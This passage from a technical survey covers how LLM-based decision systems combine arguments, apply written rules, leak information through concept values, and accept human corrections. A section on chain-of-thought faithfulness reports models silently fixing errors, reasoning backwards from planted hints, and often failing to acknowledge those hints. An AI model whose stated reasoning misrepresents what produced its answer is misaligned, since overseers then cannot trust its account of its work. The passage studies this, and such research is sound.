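- For surgery, the system had the right arguments against operating, but the LLM didn't recognise that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The researchers clarified the descriptions of two of the facts it had to extract.

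Across all patients, the share of treatment scores that matched the correct labels rose from 80.1% to 87.8%. The test set consisted of 360 artificial patients, covering every combination of five characteristics. A third of them had tumours in the thalamus, so clarifying how to treat that location could help up to 120 patients at once. Real patients vary in many more ways, so one correction would probably affect a smaller share of them, making a similar improvement harder to achieve in a hospital.

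Sharing prepared arguments also means that an error in one affects every later case. Before any correction, the share of matching scores ranged from 44% to 88% depending on the LLM and settings, and Dejl and colleagues attribute this wide range to such errors.

### What the aggregation rule assumes

DF-QuAD combines arguments using the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. This is reasonable if each argument is a separate reason, but it overcounts arguments that overlap. It can also let many moderate arguments outweigh a few strong ones. For example, four supporting arguments of strength 0.6 combine to 0.97, while two attacking arguments of strength 0.8 combine to 0.96.

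The totals also cannot exceed 1, so once one attacker has a strength of 1, further attackers change nothing. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, give the example of a claim with two attackers and one supporter, all at 1. Each side totals 1, so the claim keeps its base score, as it would with no attackers or supporters.

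Other rules add up the strengths instead. Let d be the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers'. A rule called quadratic energy moves the base score towards 1 or 0 by the fraction

d² / (1 + d²)

This has no ceiling on either side. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) notes that quadratic energy satisfies strict monotonicity, which DF-QuAD does not. Strict monotonicity roughly means that making an argument stronger always has some effect. But squaring d makes small leads count for very little. In the Kepler example, a lead of 0.15 would move a neutral claim to 0.511, compared with 0.575 under DF-QuAD.

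Alfano and colleagues compare four rules on a short debate about AI and jobs. The claim starts at 0.5, with one attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2.

| Rule | How it uses the arguments | Claim's strength |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | combines each side, then takes the lead | 0.19 |
| MLP-based | adds d to the claim's log-odds | 0.35 |
| Quadratic energy | moves the score by d² / (1 + d²) | 0.37 |
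| Euler-based | puts d in an exponential formula | 0.41 |

The paper reports 0.62 for the MLP-based rule, but its formula gives 0.35. The rule is a logistic regression in which every supporter has a weight of 1 and every attacker a weight of −1, so it closely resembles the weighted sums that IDEA and BIRD use.

With a single cut-off at 0.5, all four rules give a verdict of false. With cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3, DF-QuAD still gives false, but the other three give uncertain. The choice of rule therefore matters more when there are more possible verdicts, and experiments suggest the same. When Freedman and colleagues replaced DF-QuAD with quadratic energy in their true-or-false system, accuracy changed by at most 5 percentage points. It didn't change for neutral claims with one argument on each side, because both rules then favour the side whose argument has the higher score. In the system with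 three verdicts, they retrained four scorers with quadratic energy. One gained almost 10 points on one test collection, but neither rule was consistently better.

Adding up strengths also has a drawback, which is that only the difference between the two sides counts. If every argument has a strength of 1, quadratic energy lowers a claim with a base score of 1 to 0.2 whether it has two attackers and no supporters or seven attackers and five supporters, although the second debate is much closer. Alfano and colleagues propose scaling the difference by the total strength of all the arguments, which gives the claim 0.2 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Whether 0.9 is right for a claim with more attackers than supporters depends on how much the base score should count, which someone has to decide before the system can give a verdict.

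## Deciding by rules that people have written

In law, public benefits and company policy, the rules usually exist before anyone builds a system to apply them. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes CalFresh, California's version of the main US food-assistance programme (SNAP). A state manual sets out detailed requirements on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status, and counties must send applicants a notice explaining the legal basis for each decision. A decision module for such a programme needs no training examples, and the LLM only establishes the facts.

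### A rule with two conditions and an exception

Suppose a simplified benefit goes to people who live in the county and earn less than $2,000 a month, unless they study at least half-time:

eligible = resident ∧ low income ∧ ¬student

An applicant writes that she moved to Fresno in March, earns $1,400 a month at a bakery and takes a full course load at the city college. The answering model extracts three facts, each with the passage that supports it:

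| Fact | Value | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the county | yes | "moved to Fresno in March" |
| Monthly income | $1,400 | "$1,400 a month at a bakery" |
| Studies at least half-time | yes | "a full course load" |

The module applies the rule and records a trace:

1. She lives in the county, so she meets the residence condition.
2. $1,400 is below $2,000, so she meets the income condition.
3. She studies at least half-time, so the exception applies.
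4. Verdict: not eligible, because of the student exception.

The LLM reports the income but doesn't compare it with the limit. If the county raises the limit, someone changes one number in the module and the LLM's task stays the same.

Real exceptions often have exceptions of their own. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested whether LLMs can follow such chains when they receive both the rule and the facts. One invented law requires spacecraft crew to have 500 flight hours and a licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), but not on orbital missions (C), and anyone with 1,000 flight hours is always exempt (D). As a formula, the requirement is

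A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right. It got the other seven wrong in all ten repeats, including one where it rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence. It did worse when the prompt warned about exceptions, approving 20 ineligible people. By April, under the same model name and with the original prompt, it got 67 cases right.

Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, a company that develops a rule engine for such decisions. Their engine got every case right, but its own rules define the right answers, so this shows only that the engine executes its rules correctly. A more useful advantage is that its verdicts don't change when a supplier updates an LLM. Simpson and colleagues stress that correct execution doesn't guarantee that the rules are a correct reading of the law.

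### From a text to a verdict in three steps

In *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2025) start from text instead of ready-made facts. They test their method on hearsay, which US evidence rules define as an out-of-court statement offered to prove the truth of what it asserts. One case concerns whether Martin punched James. The evidence is that Martin smiled and nodded when an officer at the scene asked if he had done it.

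1. **Identify the entities.** The LLM finds the disputed issue (whether Martin punched James), the statement (the smile and nod) and the assertion (that Martin punched James).
2. **Extract their properties.** The LLM decides which properties from a fixed list apply, and explains why. The nod counts as a statement because it answers a question. It happened out of court, and it serves to prove what it asserts.
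3. **Apply the rule.** A solver checks whether the properties satisfy the formula for hearsay. Here they do.

Sadowski and Chudziak tested six answering models on about 95 cases. They compared the method with chain of thought and with few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few solved cases and then answers directly. They also tried asking about properties in opposite pairs, such as "in court" and "out of court", because LLMs tend to confirm whichever property they are asked about. In another version, the LLM received the same definitions but did everything in one call, without the solver. The table shows F1 scores for the hearsay label, in percent.

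| Answering model | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Three steps | Three steps, paired properties | One call, no solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 69.9 | 72.2 | 70.3 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| o1 | 71.4 | 76.7 | 78.4 | 92.9 | 83.5 |
| o3-mini | 74.0 | 65.8 | 73.0 | 86.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 69.4 | 65.1 | 69.9 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.4 | 70.4 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 72.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2 | 80.5 | 71.4 | 70.1 | 75.0 |

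The result for o1 is impressive, but the other four models did worse with paired properties than with few-shot prompting. The 86.7 for o3-mini seems to be a mistake, since the precision and recall in the same table give about 80. Without pairs, the solver version beat the single call only for Llama, and barely. Llama found every real instance of hearsay this way, but fewer than half of the cases it labelled hearsay were hearsay. If a model too readily marks every property as present, a rule that joins the properties with "and" can't correct the error.

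A follow-up with eleven newer models, *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), found a clearer average gain. It added the tasks of judging whether a scientific text applies a method to a problem and whether a statement about who may join a clinical trial follows from the trial's criteria. The three steps averaged an F1 score of 79.8, compared with 75.2 for few-shot prompting. Paired properties now lowered the score to 74.8. On hearsay alone, the gain was 2.8 points, which was not statistically significant. o3 gained 17.2 points and Claude 4.5 Haiku lost 16.1.

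When the LLM, rather than the solver, drew the conclusion from the extracted properties, the average fell to 70.1. Sadowski and Chudziak take this as evidence that even simple rules benefit from a solver. But the largest drop, about 20 points, was on the clinical trials, where the rule's only real condition is that the statement follows from the criteria. The LLM has therefore already given the verdict in step 2, and the solver passes it on. The drop suggests that letting the LLM reconsider its answer did harm, which is little evidence of the logic's value.

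Simpson and colleagues also tested their engine on a hearsay task, where it raised accuracy from 76.6% to 90.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 83.0% to 86.2% with Claude Opus 4.7. However, they had refined the instructions for this task using the test cases. On six randomly chosen tasks, the engine's advantage over these two models was not statistically significant.

### Terms that need judgement

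An open-textured term, such as "reasonable", is one whose boundaries the law leaves vague, often on purpose. According to Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, someone claiming unemployment insurance must generally have earned enough and have left the job through no fault of their own. The second condition is similarly vague. Checking earnings takes only arithmetic, but if someone quit because of unsafe staffing, an official has to determine whether that reason meets the legal standard.

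A module could have a field called "left through no fault of their own" and let the LLM fill it in. The trace would look as orderly as the one for the food benefit, but the LLM would have made the decision that matters. Hearsay presents the same problem, because the hard part is usually judging what a statement is meant to prove. In the follow-up by Sadowski and Chudziak, using the solver raised the average hearsay score by only 0.7 points compared with letting the LLM draw the conclusion.

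Rule writers can replace a vague term with narrower questions, such as whether the worker reported the danger and whether the employer had time to fix it. This moves some of the judgement into the rule, where people can debate it. But a worker with a good reason not to report the danger would then fail a test that isn't in the law.

### Wrong facts and missing rules

Suppose the applicant for the food benefit had written that her brother takes a full course load, and the LLM recorded her as the student. The module would deny her the benefit by correctly applying a real exception to incorrect information. A reviewer could catch the mistake only by comparing the recorded fact with her letter. The risk of such a mistake grows with the number of facts a rule needs.

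*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) contains a small example of such a mismatch. Two LLM agents independently extract facts from a Chinese drug case, and a solver applies the criminal code to them. The case summary gives 10 grams of MDMA, but the extracted facts list a net weight of 6.0 grams. This may just be a slip in the paper, but weight thresholds determine the sentencing band, and a solver would apply the code equally well to either number.

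Some decisions have no rule that settles them. Sadowski and Chudziak tested their method on diagnosing upper respiratory infections, where the same symptoms can fit several illnesses. The LLM extracted the symptoms correctly, but the method's F1 score was 14.5, compared with 97.9 for few-shot prompting. The method used real diagnostic criteria, but they weren't enough to identify the illness.

Cases can also arise that the writers of legal rules didn't foresee. If an applicant lives on a boat that moves between two counties, a yes/no field for residence forces the LLM to pick an answer. The trace then shows an ordinary resident or non-resident, so nobody reading it learns that the rule has a gap.

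### Writing and maintaining the rules

Translating a statute into a program can leave things out. Computer scientists wrote the hearsay formula, and it omits the exclusions in the real rule. US courts generally don't treat a party's own statement as hearsay when the opposing side offers it, so Martin's nod might not count as hearsay if he were the defendant. The volume of law is also a problem. Magesh and colleagues note that Colorado's code on labour and employment alone runs to nearly 400,000 words.

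LLMs can draft the translation, but people still have to check it. Koumi and Kakas (2026), in *LLM-COGNICA*, have an LLM rewrite a policy in a restricted form of English that both people and a program can read. One of their examples is a company-style policy for handling requests, which includes these rules:

- IF a request comes through the helpdesk, THEN accept it.
- ONLY IF the sender is a collaborator, accept it.
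- IF the sender is a department manager, THEN ALWAYS accept it.
- IF the necessary approvals are missing, THEN ALWAYS return it.

The program treats each rule as an argument for a decision. Unlike DF-QuAD, it ranks the arguments by priority and gives them no numerical strengths. A rule with "only if" outranks one with a plain "if", and a rule with "always" outranks one without it. The program therefore rejects a helpdesk request from a non-collaborator and explains that the second rule is stronger than the first. If a manager sends a request without approvals, two "always" rules conflict, and the program reports a dilemma. The policy's owner can then decide whether managers need approvals and edit the rule.

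To measure the work involved, Koumi and Kakas had o3-mini translate 550 policies that LLMs had written, most of them only two or three sentences long. People had to correct 203 of the translations (37%). Among policies that combined ordinary "if" rules with "always" rules, 91% of the translations needed correction, because the model often missed that one rule was meant to override another. An automatic comparison of meaning hardly helped to find the faulty translations, since about the same share needed correction whether the similarity score was high or low.

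Tests can catch some mistakes. At Aethis, specialists write test cases with known outcomes, and a set of rules must pass them before it is used and after every revision. But these tests cover only the situations the specialists think of. The Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a report on using LLMs to turn SNAP and Medicaid policy into code, says that the understanding of how to do this well is still at an early stage.

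### When the facts don't settle the verdict

If the module treats a missing fact as "no", the omission can decide a case without anyone noticing. The module refuses the applicant if she doesn't mention where she lives, but approves her if she doesn't mention whether she is studying, because the exception then never applies.

A module can avoid this by trying both values of the missing fact. Someone who earns $2,500 is ineligible whether or not they study, so the module can refuse them without that fact. For someone who earns $1,400 and lives in the county, the verdict depends on whether they study, so the module should return "undetermined" and name the missing fact. This works only if the LLM leaves the field empty when the text doesn't provide the fact.

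Koumi and Kakas compared their program with o3-mini on 80 queries in which a fact was missing or two equally strong rules conflicted. The program answered "maybe" every time. Given the same translated rules, o3-mini did so 40% of the time, and 41% with more reasoning. The intended answer to all 80 queries was "maybe", so the test can't show whether the program would also give that answer when a definite one was available.

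The next step is to ask for the missing fact. In the design by Sun, a fixed policy makes that choice from an estimated signal, such as the probability that the available information is sufficient. The policy can be as simple as acting above a threshold and asking below it. Sun tested this in three experiments with Granite 4 Micro, a small model from IBM:

- **Calendar requests.** On the booking task that Sun also ran with LLaMA 3, the system with the fixed policy succeeded in every run. When the LLM chose the action itself, success fell to 75% with two details missing, 60% with three and 10% with all four.
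- **Finding a person.** The system searched 200 records using a partial description, and could ask for another attribute, check a candidate or go back. In the hardest version, checking one wrong candidate also ruled out others. The fixed policy always succeeded, while the LLM succeeded 35% of the time, even with the policy written into its prompt.
- **Searching for an answer.** The system had to decide whether the passages it had found were enough to answer a question. On 50 questions that needed more searching, success rose from 14% to 88% when the LLM only estimated sufficiency and a threshold made the choice. (Sun's text gives 12% and 86%.)

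The search experiment gives the clearest reason for separating the LLM's answers from the decision. In 64% of the failures on those 50 questions, the LLM stated that the answer was missing and then stopped searching anyway. But always searching to the limit would have succeeded on all 50, though with more searches. The result for finding a person is less informative, because the program kept track of which candidates remained and the LLM didn't receive that information. Sun expects stronger models to narrow some of the gaps.

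Some cases need a person, especially when they lack a judgement about an open-textured term. Axios reported in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that US states are increasingly using AI in benefits programmes, where a mistake about eligibility could leave people without essential support. Referring cases to staff limits that risk but gives them the hardest ones, and an LLM may not make those easier. In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues built a system that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claims; officials edit the questions and decide the claims. In a randomised trial on past cases, the system did better than the historical record and officials rated it highly, but officials in the trial who worked without it did just as well and just as fast.

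## Whether the explanation shows what produced the verdict

The applicant for the food benefit can read that the module refused her because she studies at least half-time and the rule excludes such students. Her trace is a faithful explanation, meaning that it shows what produced the verdict, because the program followed exactly those steps. Freedman and colleagues make the same claim about argument graphs. DF-QuAD computes the verdict only from the arguments, their scores and their links, so the graph explains the verdict just as a decision tree's branches explain its result.

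This holds only if people read the module that runs. TELLER's published rules, for instance, simplify the units that compute its verdicts. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) measured a similar gap in Entropy-Net, a neural network from which researchers extract logical formulas. The formulas matched the network's predictions 78% of the time for handwritten digits, 56% for intensive-care patients and 47% for bird photographs. A decision tree scored 100% on all three because it makes its predictions by following the same branches that people read.

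### Why a chain of thought gives no such guarantee

A model's answer doesn't have to follow from the steps in its chain of thought, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes several ways it can fail to. One is silent error correction. For example, a chain might state that 12 × 4 = 46, add 2 and conclude 50. The conclusion is right, but the written steps lead to 48, so some unwritten computation must have produced the 50.

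A model can also reason backwards from an answer. In one case, researchers gave a model a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote down an intermediate value of 0.8, and an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had worked back from 4 to get that value. A reader would wrongly assume that 0.8 led to the answer.

*Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledged such hints in their chains of thought. The rate was 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer and 53.9% for those that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with others. It was higher, at 77.7% and 79.4%, for hints that involved breaking rules. Unfaithful chains also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", and reports chains that omit important parts of a decision.

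If the written steps determined the answer, changing a step should usually change the answer. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made such changes in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, though their aim was to measure robustness. They chose 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that nine open-weight models had all solved. They interrupted each model's own reasoning at five points, altered the text and let the model continue eight times from each altered version. The seven kinds of alteration included paraphrases, random characters and invented facts.

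One problem is to find a two-digit number N such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times N. The equation is 500 + N = 9N − 12, so N = 64. The researchers inserted the false statement that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. This contradicts the problem, so a model that followed the statement literally would find no solution.

In most settings, the models reached the right answer in at least five of eight continuations for nearly every problem. Recovery often began with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check", so at least some of the correction was visible. Recovery also made some chains more than 200% longer. The result is encouraging for accuracy but provides little evidence about faithfulness, because a model that openly rejects a false step and a model that silently ignores it both count as robust. *RFEval* (2026) proposes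 a stricter test. The reasoning and the answer must agree with each other both before and after an alteration, and the alteration must change the position of at least one of them.

A person reading a chain of thought therefore can't tell which steps the answer depends on. With a decision module, changing an intermediate answer may also leave the verdict unchanged, as changing answer 3 did in the singer's story, but anyone can work out in advance whether a change will affect the verdict.

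### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only the step from intermediate answers to verdict. If the LLM answers that a story's background is inaccurate, its own explanation is the only one available, with all the weaknesses of a chain of thought. Smaller questions make this less of a problem, since a reviewer can check an answer like "studies at least half-time" against a letter in seconds, though "has an improper intention" is much harder to check.

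The answering model also normally sees the whole case when it answers each question. If it classifies the story as false overall, it may give answers about background and intention that fit that verdict, much as the other model chose 0.8 to arrive at 4. The trace would then list those answers as reasons for the verdict, even though the model's overall impression had produced them. The hint experiments show that LLMs can reason backwards in this way, but not how often they do so with a fixed list of questions.

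Some systems prompt the LLM directly for its overall impression. TELLER, for example, prompts it to judge whether the message is true and whether it is false. Its rule for COVID-19 news labels a message false if the LLM judges it not true, or if the background is not accurate and objective. When only the first condition applies, the full explanation is that the message is false because the LLM judged it not true. This explanation is faithful, but an editor learns no more from it than from direct prompting.

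In Argumentative LLMs, the claim's base score can already contain the LLM's own verdict. Suppose the LLM is 90% confident in a claim, which gives it a base score of 0.9, and there is one argument on each side. If the attacker's strength exceeds the supporter's by d, DF-QuAD gives the claim a final strength of 0.9 − 0.9d. This falls to 0.5 only when d reaches 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44, so if the supporter's strength is 0.5, the attacker's would have to be about 0.94 to reverse the verdict.

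The accuracy figures suggest that most of the method's accuracy comes from the base score. Freedman and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives averages over all 22, with one argument on each side where the method uses arguments.

| How the system reaches the verdict | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLM's confidence in the claim, no arguments | 66.4% |
| LLM's confidence as base score, plus arguments | 66.7% |
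| Neutral base score of 0.5, plus arguments | 61.0% |

In 15 of the 22 combinations, the first two methods' accuracies were within one percentage point of each other. This doesn't prove that they gave the same verdicts, but if they mostly did, the two arguments in the graph made little difference to the verdict, and the graph shows no reason for the number that decided it.

### How an answer can carry more than its label

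The verdict can also enter less openly, through leakage. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a system that classifies animals using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so yes/no answers can't tell them apart. But suppose the first model gives cats 0.98 for fur and 0.95 for tail, and gives dogs the reverse. A decision module that compares the two numbers will classify every animal correctly, yet its explanation, "cat, because it has fur and a tail", would fit a dog equally well.

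Leakage can also occur without such a neat code. Feng, Kothari and colleagues describe a model that gives "gray breast" a value of 0.2 because the bird has a blue breast or a gray head. A person would answer no, but the decision module can use the 0.2 as a hint about the species.

Havasi and colleagues measured the damage using photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts per photograph. They counted a photograph's concepts as correct only if all 112 were right.

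| Type of model | All concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Graded values, both steps trained together, species given most weight | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Graded values, steps trained one after the other | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Yes/no values | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes/no values, each prediction using the earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The first model named the species correctly in most cases but almost never described the bird correctly, so its concept values must have carried other information. In the last model, each concept prediction depends on the earlier ones, which lets the model learn, for example, that fur and scales exclude each other. This nearly closed the accuracy gap without graded values. However, the two yes/no models used a small neural network to get from concepts to species, while the others used a weighted sum, so their good results don't show that a readable module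 would do as well.

Leakage can occur when developers train the two steps together, or when they train the decision module afterwards on the first model's graded outputs, as in TELLER. TELLER's LLM never changes, so it can't learn to encode extra information in its outputs, but the DNF layer learns from the LLM's truth values and may pick up any pattern in them. IDEA's weights come from hypothetical applicants and benefit rules come from a manual, so neither kind of module can learn to exploit quirks in how the LLM reads real cases, although a biased reading can still change a verdict.

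### Measuring and confining leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ give about the verdict y beyond what the correct concepts c already give:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If cats and dogs are equally common, knowing that an animal has fur and a tail leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which it is. If a classifier can always identify the animal from the graded values, no uncertainty remains and the leakage is 1 bit. If it can do so only 90% of the time, with errors equally likely for both animals, about 0.47 bits remain and the leakage is 0.53 bits.

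To estimate this, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the correct concepts and another on both sets, then compare how well the two predict y. They tested the method on artificial data with controlled amounts of leakage. The estimates mostly fell as leakage fell, but a few were negative, which is impossible for the true value. Using the method on an LLM's answers would also require people to supply the correct answer to every question.

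Ragkousis and Parbhoo use the same formula, but c stands for the yes/no version of the model's own answers, so yes/no answers can't leak by their definition. By the other definition they can. Suppose a model wrongly answers "no tail" for half of all cats and never for dogs. "No tail" then identifies a cat, and the leakage by that other definition is about 0.31 bits. Makonnen and colleagues cite *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021), which found weaker but real leakage from yes/no concepts.

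TELLER's rule that counts adequate background against an entertainment story may depend on the LLM's mistakes. If the LLM was wrong when it said that real stories lacked adequate background, those wrong answers helped the rule tell real stories from fake ones.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo's method confines leakage to certain branches of a decision tree. It first builds a tree using only yes/no concepts. Where a branch ends with cases it can't separate, the method tries to extend it using the graded values of concepts already on that branch. In one example, the available concepts couldn't distinguish two woodpeckers. The extended branch separated them by whether the model gave a solid breast pattern a probability of at least 70%. A reader can see that this step depends on the model's confidence, and can choose to stop before it.

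But confining leakage also removes most of the accuracy that leakage adds. With 45 of the 112 bird concepts, the yes/no tree classified 46.5% of photographs correctly, the extended tree 47.4%, and a tree that used graded values throughout 55.6%.

### Whether leakage is always bad

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is often necessary because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of species. A model that added 500 unlabelled values identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts about as accurately. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, compared with 4.5 for two versions of the model without leakage that differed only in their random starting point.

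This is good evidence that the larger model uses the named concepts sensibly. The explanation is still incomplete, because something unnamed accounts for the 26-point difference in accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concepts are incomplete. That seems to confuse the accuracy of a verdict with the completeness of its explanation. A module that uses only yes/no answers may be wrong more often, but those answers still fully account for its verdict.

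The argument is also weaker for text, where an LLM can answer a new question without anyone labelling thousands of examples. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that this works only if people can put the missing concept into words and the LLM can judge it, which may not be true in specialised fields.

### Partial remedies

Designers can do several things to bring the explanation closer to what produced the verdict, though each has a cost.

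Yes/no answers remove small differences that a decision module could exploit. They also remove the LLM's doubt, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become yes. Feng, Kothari and colleagues compromise by letting the LLM give a probability when it is unsure, but they never train it together with the decision module. A forced yes would have hidden the problem when their bird classifier received a photograph of a dog in rainbow wings. The LLM instead gave "vibrant feathers" a 0.5 and explained that the wings had no actual feathers.

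With a neutral base score, the arguments determine the verdict. This lowered accuracy by an average of almost six percentage points in Freedman and colleagues' tests, and from 83% to 74% with GPT-4o on medical claims. The LLM's own verdict may still affect the result, because the scoring prompt tells the LLM to consider whether each argument is true. An LLM that already judges a claim false may give low scores to the arguments for it.

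**Quoted evidence**, as in the Text Bottleneck Models of Ludan and colleagues, gives a reader something to check for each answer. But the LLM may have chosen the passage after settling on the answer, as with any reason it writes. Deleting the passage and repeating the question would be a better test. If the answer stays the same, the passage probably didn't produce it, unless the text makes the same point elsewhere.

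### Explaining the LLM's own verdict

A decision module replaces the LLM's verdict with one that people can trace. Chen, Yin and Toni (2025), in *Latent Debate*, keep the LLM's verdict and try to describe how the network reached it. Their method applies to true-or-false questions and works as follows:

1. Take the network's internal state at each of the last few words of the prompt, in every layer except the final one. Each state counts as an "argument".
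2. Convert each state into the probabilities it would give to the words "True" and "False", then into a strength from −1 to 1, weighted by the importance of the word.
3. Link the arguments from left to right within each layer, and link the last one in each layer to the last one in the layer above. Arguments with the same sign support each other, and arguments with opposite signs attack.
4. Compute the strengths along these links. The sign of the final one is the predicted verdict.

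These arguments contain no reasons in words. A reader sees a grid of states that lean towards true or false. The grid can show where in the network the states conflict, but not what consideration the conflict is about.

Across six datasets, the predicted verdict matched the LLM's actual one in 83.6% of cases for Llama-8B, 92.4% for Mistral-7B and 96.6% for Llama-13B. A simple majority vote among the same states matched in 80.0%, 92.3% and 87.9%. In about one case in six for Llama-8B, the method therefore describes a route to a verdict the LLM didn't give. Even when the verdicts match, the network may not have taken the route described. The researchers also chose how to link the arguments. In a separate comparison of layouts, connecting every argument to all later ones in its layer and to those for the same word in all higher layers lowered agreement from 84.3% to 47.8%. Chen and colleagues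 acknowledge that their method is not significantly more faithful than simpler ones, such as examining a single internal state.

The method may be more useful for flagging answers that may be wrong, since disagreement among the middle layers was the strongest sign of a factual error. In principle, it could be applied to an answering model's reply to each yes/no question, the step that a decision module leaves unexplained.

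### Whether people judge verdicts better

A faithful explanation may still fail to help the person reading it. Researchers could test this by showing people a mixture of right and wrong verdicts and comparing how many wrong ones they catch with and without explanations. Clinicians gave high ratings to the readmission concepts that Feng, Kothari and colleagues' system found, which shows that the concepts made sense to experts, but not that experts could tell when a particular prediction was wrong. Freedman and colleagues' paper on argumentative LLMs leaves human evaluation to future work. Sensible-looking concepts could even make people less likely to question a verdict, especially when the LLM has misread the case.

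## What people can change, and what the change does

Suppose a caseworker compares the food-benefit decision with the applicant's letter and sees that the student is the applicant's brother, not the applicant. Correcting that fact makes the applicant eligible, and the caseworker can work this out before changing anything. Other changes affect more than this case.

| Change | Example | Cases it affects |
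|---|---|---|
| Correct an answer | Record that the applicant isn't a student | That case |
| Add or remove a question | Ask whether a news report uses inflammatory language | All later cases |
| Edit a rule or weight | Raise the income limit | All later cases |
| Add an argument | Object that an applicant's employer is about to close | One case or many, depending on the system |

When someone adds an argument to an argumentative LLM's graph, the change affects only that case. An argument added to ArgEval, the system for brain tumour treatment, also applies to later patients. Dejl and colleagues call the first local contestability and the second global contestability. ArgEval's users can also edit the list of treatments and the definitions of the facts that the LLM extracts.

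### Correcting an answer

Koh and colleagues wanted a radiologist who disagreed with a prediction to be able to change a concept and see the new result. Replacing the predicted concepts with the correct ones reduced errors in most of their models but slightly increased them in one. They had trained that model mainly to get the final label right, so its concept values no longer matched their names, and the second step had learned to rely on the mismatched values. Leakage can therefore make a model harder to control as well as harder to explain.

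Correcting one answer can also make a right verdict wrong if two mistakes had cancelled out. Suppose a false story has accurate but inadequate background and an improper intention, and the LLM wrongly answers that the background is inaccurate and adequate. The rule for the singer's story still labels it false. An editor who corrects only the answer about accuracy changes the verdict to "true".

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures how often edits fix or spoil image classifiers' predictions. The edits used the correct labels for the concepts visible in each image. On bird photographs, they fixed 60.7% of the wrong predictions but spoiled 9.9% of the right ones. Accuracy rose only from 76.5% to 83.2% because there were more than three times as many right predictions as wrong ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the edits fixed 41.1% of the wrong predictions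 and spoiled 2.7% of the right ones.

One misreading can also produce several wrong answers. If the LLM confused the applicant with her brother, it may also have recorded his income as hers. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that correcting one concept in earlier designs doesn't help correct related concepts, and proposes a model that updates them automatically. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes other methods with the same aim. Automatic updates save work, but they also change answers that nobody has checked.

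*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) goes further by storing corrections and reusing them when a new case resembles an earlier mistake. One correction can therefore affect many cases, but a reviewer can't easily predict which ones, because the system measures resemblance by comparing the network's internal encodings.

A system that responds to good corrections also responds to bad ones. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), models whose predictions depended more on their concepts improved more after right corrections and worsened more after wrong ones.

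### Adding questions to TELLER

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when TELLER gets more questions. GPT-3.5-turbo proposed new questions over several rounds, and in each round the system kept the one least similar to those it already had. The researchers then removed duplicates and questions that an LLM couldn't answer. Five remained:

1. Is the report based on facts, or mainly on speculation or opinion?
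2. Does it contain logical fallacies or misleading arguments?
3. Is it biased?
4. Does it contain spelling or grammar mistakes that suggest poor editing?
5. Does it use inflammatory language or personal attacks?

Question 1 passed the researchers' filter, but it isn't a yes/no question, so a truth value based on the words "Yes" and "No" has no clear meaning.

The additions raised accuracy in 28 of 35 combinations of model, dataset and setting, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in five. On entertainment news, accuracy rose by 0.75 to 2.7 percentage points. On political news with Llama 2 (13B), it fell from 79.41% to 78.68%, a difference of one article out of 136. The other four drops were on LIAR, and the largest was 1.2 points.

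Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that people can control the system. The results show that extra questions tend to make it more accurate, which is useful but doesn't show control. To test control, an editor would need to make a change with a particular aim, such as stopping the system from penalising satire, and the researchers would need to check whether the change achieved that aim without affecting much else.

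### Repairing a learned rule

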